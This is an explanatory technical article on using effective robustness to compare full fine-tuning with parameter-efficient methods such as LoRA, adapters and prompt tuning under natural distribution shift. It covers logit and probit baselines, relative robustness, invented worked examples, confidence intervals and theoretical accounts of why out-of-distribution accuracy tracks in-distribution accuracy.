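# Effective robustness as a control when comparing fine-tuning methods under distribution shift

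## What is compared when fine-tuning methods are tested under distribution shift?

Effective robustness measures how accurate a machine-learning model is on unfamiliar data, after correcting for its accuracy on familiar data. The correction matters because models that score well on data like their training data usually score well on other data too, so a high score on unfamiliar data may only mean that the model is better overall. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) proposed the measure for image classifiers. *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) applied it to models that answer questions about a text.

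The same difficulty arises when researchers compare ways of adapting a large model to a task. Several methods save computing resources by changing only a small part of the model, and many people expect them to preserve more of what the model could already do. But a method that changes less may also learn the task less thoroughly, and raw scores on unfamiliar data cannot separate the two effects.

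### Pretraining and the ways of fine-tuning

Most current language and image models are trained in two stages. In pretraining, a developer trains a neural network on a very large, general dataset, for instance to predict the next word of a text or match pictures with captions. This sets the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output. In fine-tuning, the developer or a user trains the network further on a smaller set of examples from one task, such as film reviews labeled positive or negative. A pretrained model applied to a task without training on that task's data is called a zero-shot model.

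Full fine-tuning updates all the weights. For a classification task, it usually adds a new final layer, which turns the network's features into a score for each label, and trains that layer along with the rest of the network. Linear probing trains only the new final layer and keeps the rest frozen at its pretrained values. It takes little compute, but it can only recombine features that pretraining has already produced, which can lower accuracy. In *Lessons and Insights from a Unifying Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that linear probing averaged 61.9% accuracy and full fine-tuning 70.0% over 19 image tasks with 1,000 training images each.

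Parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) lies between the two. *Adapters* (2023), a paper on a software library for PEFT, describes these methods as freezing a set of pretrained parameters and training a second set, which may be either new parameters or a selection of the pretrained ones. PEFT families differ in where the trained parameters sit.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is the work of Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*. It freezes a pretrained weight matrix W₀ and trains a correction to it, which is the product of two thin matrices B and A. A layer that used to compute W₀x from its input x now computes

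h = W₀x + BAx

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, with the rank r far smaller than d or k. A square matrix with 12,288 rows, a size that occurs in GPT-3, holds about 151 million weights, while at r = 4 the matrices B and A together hold about 98,000. B starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the pretrained network. After training, the user can add BA to W₀, and the adapted model then runs as fast as the original. *BaLoRA* (2026) still builds on the same equation. Hu and colleagues also note that LoRA can express roughly the same changes as full fine-tuning if r is raised to the rank of the original matrices, all of those matrices are corrected, and the biases are trained too.

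Adapters are small new layers inside a frozen network. In *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP* (Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues, 2019), each adapter reduces its d input values to a smaller number of values, m, applies a nonlinear function, expands the result back to d values and adds it to the input. Each adapter has 2md + d + m parameters. The adapters initially change their input very little, so here too training begins near the pretrained network. Houlsby and colleagues also train the network's normalisation parameters and the final classification layer, so the network is not completely frozen.

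Prefix tuning and prompt tuning keep the network's weights fixed and train extra input to it. Li and Liang (2021), in *Prefix-Tuning*, place a short series of trained vectors before the input at every layer, where they act like extra words but don't correspond to real ones. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, do this only at the input layer. For a model with 11 billion parameters, a five-token prompt has 20,480 trained parameters.

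Bias-only tuning trains a network's bias terms, the constants that a layer adds after multiplying its input by a weight matrix, and adds nothing to the body of the network. *BitFit* (Ben-Zaken, Ravfogel and Goldberg, 2021) trains these terms along with the task's classification layer. In the language model BERT, the biases make up less than 0.1% of all parameters.

These methods were designed mainly to save memory and storage. Lester and colleagues also gave a reason to expect robustness from them, because frozen weights preserve the model's general grasp of language and a small prompt has little capacity to memorise word cues that happen to work in one dataset. That limited capacity can also lower performance on the task itself. On MNLI, a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, with 393,000 training examples, Ben-Zaken and colleagues measured 85.5% for full fine-tuning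 of BERT-Large and 84.4% for bias-only tuning. In their question-answering experiment, bias-only tuning did better on small training sets and full fine-tuning did better on large ones. Two methods being compared will therefore seldom perform equally well on the task, and which one performs better can depend on the amount of training data.

### In-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy

In-distribution (ID) accuracy is accuracy on held-out data from the distribution used for fine-tuning. Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is accuracy on the same task with data from a different distribution. Both terms are defined only in relation to the fine-tuning data, so a model may well have seen material resembling the OOD test data if it was pretrained on data from the web. A zero-shot model has no fine-tuning distribution, but researchers test it on the same two datasets and plot it on the same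 chart as the fine-tuned models.

For images, the standard example is ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and its replica ImageNetV2. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built the replica by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. They drew photographs from the same website, Flickr, and from a similar period, gave crowd workers the original labelling instructions, and sampled 10,000 of the images that passed. For a model trained on ImageNet, accuracy on the original held-out images is the ID accuracy, and accuracy on the replica is the OOD accuracy. ResNet-152, a widely used image network, scored 78.3% on the original images and 67.0% on the replica. Although the replica was designed to match the original test set, Recht and colleagues reported drops of 11 to 14 points across their models.

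The text example starts from SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages in which the answer is always a stretch of the passage. For *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) had crowd workers write the same kind of questions about Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. On both datasets, the comparison replaces accuracy with F1, which measures the overlap between the words of the model's answer and those of a reference answer. A BERT-Large model fell from 92.7 on SQuAD to 80.8 on the reviews. The researchers also answered about a thousand questions from each set themselves, and their average fell from 95.1 to 92.1, so harder questions can account for only a small part of the model's drop.

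Both of these are natural shifts. Taori and colleagues use the term for test sets of unmodified images, whether from a fresh collection such as ImageNetV2, from neighbouring frames of a video, or from a search for photographs that a particular network gets wrong. A synthetic shift alters existing images by adding noise, blur or artificial fog, repainting them in another style, or making tiny changes designed to mislead a classifier. After testing 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions, Taori and colleagues concluded that robustness to synthetic shifts was at best a weak predictor of robustness to natural ones. A fine-tuning method that holds up well against added noise may therefore still do poorly on photographs from a new source.

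### Two summaries that can disagree

The obvious ways to compare models with ID and OOD scores are to rank them by OOD accuracy or by the drop from ID to OOD. Taori and colleagues give an example in which the two rankings conflict. One model scores 80% ID and 75% OOD; another scores 90% ID and 76% OOD. The second model's OOD accuracy is one point higher, but its drop is 14 points, compared with 5 for the first.

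The same conflict occurs with real models. On the Amazon questions of Miller and colleagues, the language model XLNet scored higher than BERT-Large, 81.7 to 80.8. But XLNet also dropped further from its SQuAD score of 95.1, losing 13.4 points while BERT-Large lost 11.9.

OOD accuracy can make a model look robust when it may simply be better at the task. The drop from ID to OOD accuracy can favor weak models. For example, a classifier that guesses at random among 1,000 equally common labels is right 0.1% of the time on any test set, so its accuracy does not drop under any shift. Taori and colleagues would like to call the 80% model in their example more robust, but the two models' ID and OOD accuracies alone do not establish that. The comparison also needs the OOD accuracy expected of an ordinary model with 80% or 90% ID accuracy. Effective robustness estimates this from a baseline fitted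 to a set of reference models, and counts only the OOD accuracy above that baseline.

### Three explanations for a smaller drop

Suppose both models in the example come from the same pretrained network. Full fine-tuning produced the one that fell from 90% to 76%, and LoRA or another PEFT method produced the one that fell from 80% to 75%. The smaller drop has three possible explanations.

The PEFT model may sit lower on a line relating ID to OOD accuracy that all models share. Any model with 80% ID accuracy would then score about 75% OOD, however it was trained, and the method would deserve no credit. This explanation holds only if the gap between ID and OOD accuracy widens as ID accuracy rises, which does not happen on every shift. On ImageNetV2, AlexNet, with 56.5% ID accuracy, lost 12.5 points, while ResNet-152 lost 11.3. On the Amazon questions, a model that scored 77.2 on SQuAD lost 21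 points, while BERT-Large lost 11.9. On shifts like these, a model lower on the line looks less robust, so comparing gaps puts PEFT at a disadvantage.

PEFT may also just match an earlier stage of full fine-tuning. Both methods start from the same pretrained network, and full fine-tuning may reach 80% ID accuracy on its way to 90%, and at that stage still have more of the robustness it got from pretraining. If it scores 75% OOD at that point, PEFT's advantage comes only from having moved less far from the pretrained network. Full fine-tuning with fewer steps or a lower learning rate (the size of each update) could then give the same result. PEFT would still take less storage, but its robustness advantage would not come from the method itself.

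The remaining possibility is that PEFT reaches higher OOD accuracy than full fine-tuning can reach at the same ID accuracy under any settings. Restricting which parameters can change would then affect the kind of solution training finds, not only how far training gets. Lester and colleagues' argument about frozen weights gives reason to hope for this outcome, which is the only one of these that would justify calling PEFT itself more robust.

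A matched-accuracy comparison separates them. It compares the OOD accuracy of models with the same ID accuracy, and here it uses two references. The first is the baseline line. The second is the full fine-tuning frontier, which is the best OOD accuracy that full fine-tuning reaches at each level of ID accuracy when the experimenter varies its learning rate, duration and other settings. The table continues the example, with invented figures for the two references.

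| Explanation | Baseline line at 80% ID | Full fine-tuning frontier at 80% ID | PEFT model at 80% ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower on a shared line | 75% OOD | 75% OOD | 75% OOD |
| Earlier stop on the same path | 68% OOD | 75% OOD | 75% OOD |
| Out of reach for full fine-tuning | 68% OOD | 71% OOD | 75% OOD |

In the last two rows, the PEFT model has the same effective robustness, seven points above the baseline line. Effective robustness alone can therefore rule out the shared line, but it cannot distinguish the effect of stopping early from a gain due to the method. That distinction requires the frontier. An experimenter who keeps only the final, fully fine-tuned model has one point on the frontier, at 90% ID accuracy, and no PEFT model at that accuracy to compare it with. When PEFT has the higher ID accuracy, as it can on small training sets, there may also be no full fine-tuning run that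 reaches the same accuracy.

Sampling error limits how small a difference these comparisons can detect. With 10,000 test images, Recht and colleagues calculate a 95% confidence interval of up to one point either side of a measured accuracy. On a test of that size, the four-point margin in the last row of the table would be clearly larger than sampling error, but the one-point difference between 75% and 76% in the original example would not.

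## How is effective robustness calculated?

Most of the work in calculating effective robustness is estimating the baseline, which is the OOD accuracy expected of an ordinary model at each level of ID accuracy. Taori and colleagues estimated it in 2020 from a large collection of ImageNet classifiers, and later papers have mostly used the same procedure with small changes.

### From reference models to ρ

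1. Choose the reference models. Taori and colleagues used 78 "standard" models, ranging from AlexNet to the much newer EfficientNet. Their developers had trained them only on the usual 1,000-class ImageNet training set and had not used any technique aimed at robustness.
2. Measure the ID and OOD accuracy of each reference model. If the OOD test set covers only some of the labels, compute ID accuracy on those labels too. ObjectNet, a test set of objects photographed in varied scenes, shares 113 classes with ImageNet, so only those classes count on either side.
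3. Apply the logit function to every accuracy p, written as a fraction: logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)).
4. Fit a straight line to the transformed points: logit(OOD) = a + b × logit(ID).
5. Turn the line's predictions back into accuracies. This gives the baseline β, which for an ID accuracy x is β(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b × logit(x))).
6. Take the model f under study and compute ρ(f) = acc_OOD(f) − β(acc_ID(f)).

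The line is straight only on the logit scale, but ρ is expressed in percentage points. A model that behaves like the reference models has a ρ near zero, and a model with a negative ρ does worse on the shifted data than expected from its ID accuracy.

*The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues, 2021) gives the coefficients of such a line for the shift from ImageNet to ImageNetV2 as a = −0.4896 and b = 0.9225. ResNet-152 has 78.3% ID accuracy, which is 1.283 on the logit scale. The predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 is therefore 0.694 on the logit scale, or 66.7%. Its measured accuracy is 67.0%, so its ρ is about 0.3 points. Taori and colleagues list 0.27, using their own fit.

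Other papers calculate effective robustness differently. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) averages OOD accuracy over several ImageNet shifts before fitting the line. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (2024) replaces the logit with a similar function, the probit, and takes its baseline from models trained from scratch on the ID data. Values of ρ from different papers may therefore not be comparable, even for the same model.

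### Why the accuracies need rescaling

Accuracy cannot go below 0% or above 100%, but a straight line can. Recht and colleagues fitted one to raw accuracies on ImageNet and its replica:

OOD = 1.11 × ID − 20.2 points

For ResNet-152 this also gives 66.7%. The formula does badly at low accuracies. Fisher vectors, an image-classification method that predates deep networks, scored 35.1% on the original images and 24.1% on the replica. The formula predicts 18.8% on the replica, more than five points too low, while the logit line of Andreassen and colleagues gives 25.8%. The formula predicts a negative replica accuracy for any model below about 18% ID accuracy.

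The logit removes the problem by stretching the range from 0 to 1 over the whole number line. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 2.2, and 99% becomes 4.6. A percentage point of accuracy counts for more near the ends. Going from 50% to 55% adds 0.20 on the logit scale, while going from 90% to 95%, which halves the error rate, adds 0.75. Taori and colleagues chose the logit partly because gains at high accuracy represent more progress and partly because it gave the straightest lines in their data.

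The probit has much the same effect as the logit. It is Φ⁻¹(p), the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function, and gives the value below which a share p of the distribution lies. It turns 50% into 0, 90% into 1.28 and 99% into 2.33. Apart from a constant factor, the two scales nearly agree in the middle of the range, but the logit stretches the extremes more. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) used the probit and found that either scale gave much more precise linear trends than raw accuracy.

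Andreassen and colleagues compared all three scales by R², the share of the variation that the line accounts for. Their second dataset was CIFAR-10, which has small images in ten classes and also has a replica test set.

| Scale | R² on CIFAR-10 | R² on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Raw accuracy | 0.981 | 0.984 |
| Probit | 0.996 | 0.995 |
| Logit | 0.998 | 0.996 |

The choice between probit and logit makes little difference here. The probit does have a simple model behind it, which Recht and colleagues worked out. Suppose that the difficulty of the images in a test set follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and that a model with skill s classifies an image of difficulty d correctly with probability Φ(s − d). Averaging over the images gives

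accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

On the probit scale, accuracy is (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1), which rises linearly with skill s. This holds for the ID test set, with μ₁ and σ₁, and for the OOD test set, with μ₂ and σ₂. Eliminating s makes OOD accuracy a linear function of ID accuracy on this scale, with slope √(σ₁² + 1) / √(σ₂² + 1) and intercept (μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₂² + 1). Harder images in the OOD set lower the line, and a wider spread of difficulty there flattens it. Recht and colleagues offer this as an illustration of how a line could arise and say it should not be taken as the true explanation.

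*Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020) fitted two joined line segments to the raw accuracies of 66 ImageNet models. The R² was 0.997, within 0.0004 of the probit fit's, so the paper suggests that the good probit fit may be a coincidence. The choice between these curves hardly matters for computing ρ as long as the curve follows the reference models closely. It matters more if someone extends the curve to accuracies that no reference model reaches, because curves that agree on the data can diverge beyond it.

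Rescaling does not make every relationship linear. ImageNet-A contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 score close to chance on it, and above that level each additional point on ImageNet comes with at least eight on ImageNet-A. Taori and colleagues therefore fitted a separate line on each side of the bend. When one of the paper's NeurIPS reviewers asked what users should do if the logit line did not fit a future dataset, another replied that users could be expected to think about their results before fitting one. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) later reported relationships that stayed curved even on the probit scale, on datasets with spurious correlations, where an irrelevant feature tends to accompany a label. Anyone computing ρ should therefore plot the reference models first to check that a line fits.

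### What the 2020 testbed showed

Taori and colleagues tested 204 models, including 78 standard models, 86 with an intervention meant to increase robustness and 30 trained on substantially more data (these counts add up to 194, not 204). The interventions included special data augmentation, architecture changes and adversarial training, which trains a model on images with tiny changes chosen to mislead it. Taori and colleagues also released the code and data, so other researchers can add a model in a few lines and compare it with the same baseline.

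On ImageNetV2, most interventions left a model close to the line. Among models more accurate than a ResNet-50, the main exceptions were trained on more data. A ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes had a ρ of 2.1 points, and several networks trained on a billion Instagram images had about 1.5. But more data did not always help, since a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images from a Google dataset had a ρ of −0.23.

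Taori and colleagues found that training on less data did not change effective robustness (ρ). When they cut the ImageNet training set to as little as 1/32 of its images, accuracy fell on both test sets, as the linear fit predicts. Scores on synthetic shifts had little correlation with ρ on ImageNetV2, at 0.24 for image corruptions and −0.05 for adversarial attacks.

These results describe the models of 2020. A year later, Andreassen and colleagues still described a ρ above one point as exceedingly rare, but they identified a striking exception, the zero-shot version of CLIP, which is a model trained to match images with text.

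### Relative robustness

A method can raise ρ and still make a model worse. If it lowers ID accuracy a lot and OOD accuracy a little less than the line predicts, the model ends up above the line but with lower scores on both test sets. Taori and colleagues therefore defined a second measure, relative robustness. For a model f and a version f′ of it with the intervention,

τ(f′) = acc_OOD(f′) − acc_OOD(f)

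Adversarial training shows why τ is needed. ImageNet-Vid-Robust consists of groups of similar video frames. ID accuracy is a model's accuracy on one chosen frame from each group. For OOD accuracy, a model gets credit only if it also classifies up to 20 neighbouring frames correctly. On this test, the adversarially trained models had an average ρ of 6.7 points, among the largest gains on the natural shifts in the study, but their average τ was −8.5 points.

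The two averages cover different models, however. The 6.7 is for all the adversarially trained models, while the −8.5 is only for those built on a ResNet-50, which had an average ρ of 4.3. Despite their positive average ρ, these ResNet-50 models were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the shifted frames than a ResNet-50 without adversarial training.

An intervention is useful only if both ρ and τ are positive. If τ is positive but ρ is zero, OOD accuracy rose only as much as the gain in ID accuracy would predict. That improvement may be welcome, but any other way of making the model better at the task would be expected to produce it too. For a ResNet-50 trained on JPEG-compressed images and tested on single frames from YTBB-Robust, another video dataset, ρ was 5.4 points and τ was 6.3 points, but this gain did not carry over consistently to the other natural shifts.

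Computing τ also requires choosing which model to use as f. A NeurIPS reviewer objected that the paper did not specify how to choose f, for instance when the intervention is itself a new architecture. In fine-tuning comparisons, the obvious candidate is the fully fine-tuned version of the same pretrained model.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that the reference models give the line

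logit(OOD) = 0.2 + 0.4 × logit(ID)

Full fine-tuning of a pretrained model reaches 90% ID accuracy. The logit of 0.90 is 2.197, so the line gives 0.2 + 0.4 × 2.197 = 1.079, which converts back to a predicted OOD accuracy of 74.6%. The fully fine-tuned model's actual OOD accuracy is also 74.6%. Three adapter methods start from the same pretrained model. Two of them reach 82% ID accuracy, for which the line predicts 69.1% OOD accuracy.

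| Model | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Drop | Predicted OOD accuracy | ρ | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 90% | 74.6% | 15.4 | 74.6% | 0 | – |
| Adapter A | 82% | 69.1% | 12.9 | 69.1% | 0 | −5.5 |
| Adapter B | 82% | 73.0% | 9.0 | 69.1% | +3.9 | −1.6 |
| Adapter C | 90% | 76.0% | 14.0 | 74.6% | +1.4 | +1.4 |

Adapter A's ρ is zero because its accuracy drops under the shift by the amount expected of any reference model with 82% ID accuracy. Adapter A is less accurate than full fine-tuning on both test sets, but its drop is 2.5 points smaller. A paper that reported only drops could present this as a gain in robustness.

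Adapter B has the smallest drop and the highest ρ, so it has higher OOD accuracy than its ID accuracy predicts. It is still 1.6 points less accurate than full fine-tuning on the shifted data. A user who cares only about that data should choose full fine-tuning, unless the adapter's lower storage use matters more than the difference in accuracy.

Adapter C has a larger drop than either of the others, but it is the only one that improves on full fine-tuning. It matches full fine-tuning's ID accuracy, and its OOD accuracy is 1.4 points higher.

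### When a less fitted model has the smaller drop

Adapter A's smaller drop depends on the baseline's slope in ordinary accuracy, which is the number of points of OOD accuracy the baseline gains for each point of ID accuracy. A less fitted model on the line has a smaller drop if this slope is below one and a larger drop if it is above one.

This slope is different from b, the slope on the logit scale. At an ID accuracy x, it is

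b × β(x)(1 − β(x)) / (x(1 − x))

In the invented example, the baseline gains 0.58 points of OOD accuracy per point of ID accuracy at 82% ID accuracy and 0.84 at 90%. The gain is below one throughout that range, so Adapter A looks good. The ImageNetV2 line of Andreassen and colleagues, by contrast, predicts 71.3% OOD accuracy at 82% ID and 82.3% at 90%, a drop of 10.7 points for the weaker model and 7.7 for the stronger one. Although its b of 0.92 is below one, this baseline gains about 1.4 points of OOD accuracy per point of ID accuracy over the same range.

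Published fitted slopes fall on both sides of one. In raw accuracy, Recht and colleagues found slopes of 1.69 for CIFAR-10 and 1.11 for ImageNet. Miller and colleagues found slopes of 0.92, 1.02, 1.19 and 1.36 for F1 on four new question-answering test sets. On the probit scale, all four slopes were below one (0.83 to 0.95), so a reader who saw only the probit plot could easily get the direction of the effect wrong.

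### Comparing models at the same ID accuracy

Since ρ depends on the baseline, a dispute about the reference models can become a dispute about the result. There is one case in which this cannot happen. Let f and g be two models with the same ID accuracy x. Then

ρ(f) − ρ(g) = [acc_OOD(f) − β(x)] − [acc_OOD(g) − β(x)] = acc_OOD(f) − acc_OOD(g)

When two models have the same ID accuracy, the baseline β is the same for both and cancels, so the difference in their effective robustness equals the difference in their OOD accuracy. If g is the fully fine-tuned model, this difference is also τ. An experimenter who can bring two methods to the same ID accuracy therefore doesn't need reference models to tell which is more robust on that test set, or by how much.

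When the ID accuracies differ, the baseline comes back in:

ρ(f) − ρ(g) = [acc_OOD(f) − acc_OOD(g)] − [β(acc_ID(f)) − β(acc_ID(g))]

For Adapter B and full fine-tuning, the first bracket is −1.6 points and the second is −5.5, so the advantage is 3.9 points. The −1.6 comes from measured OOD scores, but the −5.5 comes entirely from the line. Replacing the invented line with the ImageNetV2 line raises the advantage to 9.4 points. Adapter C's advantage over full fine-tuning is 1.4 points under both lines.

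Two runs seldom have exactly the same ID accuracy. The resulting error in the comparison is roughly the mismatch multiplied by the baseline's slope, measured in ordinary accuracy. At 90% on the invented line, a half-point mismatch shifts the comparison by about 0.4 points, which is small compared with Adapter B's 3.9 points but not with Adapter C's 1.4.

### Uncertainty in the test scores and in the line

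Papers on effective robustness usually express the sampling error of a measured accuracy with Clopper-Pearson intervals, which are computed from the binomial distribution of the number of correct answers. If the true accuracy were at the lower end of a 95% interval, a score at least as high as the observed one would occur 2.5% of the time, and if it were at the upper end, a score at least as low would occur equally often. For ResNet-152, Recht and colleagues report a 95% interval of 66.1% to 67.9% on the 10,000 images of the replica. Taori and colleagues draw 99.5% intervals, which are wider.

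Confidence intervals are much wider on small test sets. ImageNet-Vid-Robust has 1,109 images, so a model that scores 70% on single frames has a 95% confidence interval of nearly three points on either side. Many of the ρ values in the testbed are smaller than that margin.

Both accuracies contribute to the error in ρ. An error in OOD accuracy changes ρ by the same amount, while an error in ID accuracy is multiplied by the slope of the baseline. If both test sets in the invented example had 10,000 images, and the line were known exactly, the 95% margin would be about one point for Adapters B and C. Adapter B's 3.9 would far exceed that margin, and Adapter C's 1.4 would exceed it only slightly. The margin for the direct comparison of Adapter C with full fine-tuning would be about 1.2 points if the two models' errors were independent. Because both models are tested on the same images, analyzing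 the images on which they disagree can usually narrow this margin.

The line is also uncertain because it is fitted to a limited number of models. The bootstrap estimates how much the line would vary with a different set of models. Taori and colleagues drew models at random from their reference set with replacement, so some appeared several times and others not at all. They fitted a new line to that sample and repeated this 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the resulting lines forms a band around the original. Recht and colleagues did the same with 100,000 samples and estimated an ImageNet slope of 1.11, with a 95% interval of 1.07 to 1.19.

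A narrow band means that the average trend is well known, but individual models can still lie well off it. In the ImageNetV2 results of Taori and colleagues, the standard ResNet-50 has a ρ of −0.77 and a standard Wide ResNet-101 has −0.87, while one ResNet-50 with a different training procedure, also classed as standard, has +0.98. Nobody designed these networks to be more or less robust. If a fine-tuned model has a ρ of one point, that may therefore come from the network it started from, and comparing it with full fine-tuning of the same network can test this. The bootstrap also takes the pool of reference models as given, so a narrow band is no evidence that the pool was suitable.

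## When does out-of-distribution accuracy follow in-distribution accuracy?

Effective robustness assumes that the OOD accuracy of ordinary models can be predicted from their ID accuracy. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller et al., 2021) found that it can on a wide range of image datasets. Later work found datasets on which the relationship is weak, and others on which the models with the highest ID accuracy have the lowest OOD accuracy. A method that fits the fine-tuning data less closely can therefore look robust, fragile or neither, depending on which kind of dataset the experimenter uses.

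### How regular the relationship can be

Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models and ran about 100,000 evaluations on them and their training checkpoints. The models ranged from nearest neighbours, random forests and kernel machines to modern convolutional networks, and differed in training set size, random seed and optimisation algorithm. For each pair of datasets, they plotted every model's OOD accuracy against its ID accuracy on the probit scale and measured how well a straight line fitted the points.

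| ID data | What changes in the OOD data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | New collection of similar images (CIFAR-10.2) | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | New collection of similar images (ImageNetV2) | 219 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | Same classes, images taken from ImageNet (CINIC-10) | 949 | 0.991 |
| Satellite images | Later years, scored on the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Rendered objects | Lighting and textures | 39 | 0.975 |
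| CIFAR-10 | Artificially changed brightness | 519 | 0.940 |
| Wildlife photographs, pretrained models | Different cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs, models trained from scratch | Different cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

The satellite and wildlife tasks come from WILDS, a collection of datasets with shifts that occur in real applications. The satellite training images date from 2002 to 2013, and the OOD images from 2016 to 2018. The wildlife photographs come from automatic cameras, which differ in angle, lighting and background. On the wildlife task, pretrained models follow a different line from models trained from scratch, so the table lists them separately.

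Older theory did not predict that OOD accuracy would follow ID accuracy so closely. It usually guarantees only that a model's ID and OOD accuracies differ by no more than some measure of distance between the two distributions. If that distance is 0.3, a model with 80% ID accuracy may have any OOD accuracy from 50% to 100%. In Miller and colleagues' data, OOD accuracy was often well below ID accuracy but almost fully predictable from it. Old methods such as nearest neighbours fell on the same line as deep networks.

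### Fitting less moves a model along the line

The experiments in *Accuracy on the Line* that matter most for comparing fine-tuning methods are those in which Miller and colleagues deliberately made models worse. Using CIFAR-10 and its replica CIFAR-10.2, they varied the settings that control model size, regularisation and optimisation. They also tested networks after every epoch (one pass through the training data) and trained models on random subsets of 1% to 80% of the training images. ID accuracy varied widely, but the models stayed on the original line, with an R² of 0.99 in each of the three experiments. The same held on CINIC-10, CIFAR-10 with artificial fog, the rendered objects and the satellite images.

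A method that merely fits less should therefore have a ρ of about zero on shifts like these, as Adapter A did in the worked example. If a PEFT method has a clearly positive ρ on such a shift, weak fitting alone does not explain it.

This conclusion carries over to fine-tuning only in part, because the networks in these experiments started from random weights. A pretrained network may start above the line and may stay there if fine-tuning stops early. Miller and colleagues also fine-tuned networks pretrained on ImageNet. On the CIFAR-10 replicas and the satellite images, these networks fell on the same line as networks trained from scratch. On the wildlife photographs, they fell off that line, and the relationship between ID and OOD accuracy also changed with the weight decay, a setting that penalises large weights. Ordinary regularisation can therefore change a fine-tuned model's ρ on some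 datasets, even when all its weights are trainable.

### Three accounts of the line

*Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) gives a simple example of how a linear relationship between accuracies on two test sets could arise. In the example, both test sets mix easy and hard images, but in different proportions. If a model's accuracies on the easy and hard images are both linear functions of a single number, its accuracy on one test set is a linear function of its accuracy on the other. The paper offers this only as an illustration, since real test sets contain many more kinds of image. The two more developed accounts make different assumptions, and each suggests a way the linear relationship could fail to hold.

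**A Gaussian model.** Miller and colleagues consider a task with two equally common labels, y = +1 and y = −1. For each label, the input x follows a normal distribution with mean yμ and variance σ² in every direction. A linear classifier with weights θ predicts the sign of θᵀx, the weighted sum of the coordinates of x.

1. The quantity y·θᵀx has mean θᵀμ and standard deviation σ‖θ‖, and the classifier is right when this quantity is positive. Its ID accuracy is therefore Φ(θᵀμ / (σ‖θ‖)), with Φ as in the definition of the probit.
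2. The shift changes the mean from μ to αμ + κΔ and the standard deviation from σ to γσ. Here Δ is a random direction of length one, and α, κ and γ are fixed positive numbers.
3. Repeating the first step with the new values and taking the probit of both accuracies gives

probit(OOD) = (α/γ) × probit(ID) + κθᵀΔ / (γσ‖θ‖)

4. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction chosen without knowledge of it. The last term therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions, and what remains is a line with slope α/γ.

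Miller and colleagues simulated this with d = 100,000, α = 0.7, κ = 0.5 and γ = 1. A classifier with 90% ID accuracy should have about 81.5% OOD accuracy, whether it reached 90% through good training on little data or poor training on a lot of data. Linear classifiers matched this prediction, as did some nonlinear classifiers, which the proof does not cover.

The crucial assumption is that the classifier's weights do not depend on the direction of the shift. An adversary who knows the classifiers can choose a direction that hurts some of them much more than others. Pretraining can also break the assumption, because the extra data may contain information about the shift. The pretrained model may then have higher out-of-distribution accuracy than the line predicts.

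The model also needs the shift to leave the shape of the data's spread unchanged. Suppose instead that the ID data have covariance matrix Σ, with more variation in some directions than in others, and that the shift adds noise of variance s² equally in all directions. The accuracies on the probit scale become

ID: θᵀμ / √(θᵀΣθ)

OOD: θᵀμ / √(θᵀΣθ + s²‖θ‖²)

Two classifiers can now have the same ID accuracy but different OOD accuracy, because the added noise hurts the one with larger weights more. Miller and colleagues note that ridge regularisation, which keeps weights small, improves robustness in this setting. So restricting a model's weights can in principle raise ρ, and one cannot assume that every restriction only moves the model down the line.

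In *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, Mania and Sra start from the observation that image classifiers tend to be right and wrong on the same images, and they make no assumption about the shape of the data. For two models, they define the dominance probability as the chance that the less accurate model is right on an example that the more accurate one gets wrong. Among 66 ImageNet models, this probability was below 9% for every pair and below 5% for 76% of the pairs.

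Suppose three models have ID accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%, and each is right on every example that a weaker one gets right. Then 10% of ID examples are ones that only the weakest model gets wrong, and another 10% are ones that only the strongest gets right. A distribution shift can change how common each group is. If it changes both by the same factor, the three models lie exactly on a line when OOD accuracy is plotted against ID accuracy. If the factors differ, the middle model falls off the line between the other two, but not by much as long as the shift is mild.

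Mania and Sra measure how mild a shift is by comparing how often each pattern of right and wrong answers occurs before and after it, for every set of three models, leaving out the examples on which all three agree. From ImageNet to ImageNetV2, the frequency of each pattern fell by at most 31% or rose by at most 38%, apart from additive allowances of less than one percentage point. Under a shift of that size, the middle model in the example can be at most 5.5 points from the line through the other two.

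Neither nested mistakes nor a mild shift is enough alone. Mania and Sra construct a large shift under which the three models still make nested mistakes but have OOD accuracies of 50%, 90% and 90%, which puts the middle model 20 points off the line. They also construct a shift as mild as the one to ImageNetV2 for three models whose mistakes are independent. These models have OOD accuracies of 64.6%, 57.3% and 82.6%, which puts the middle model 16.3 points off the line.

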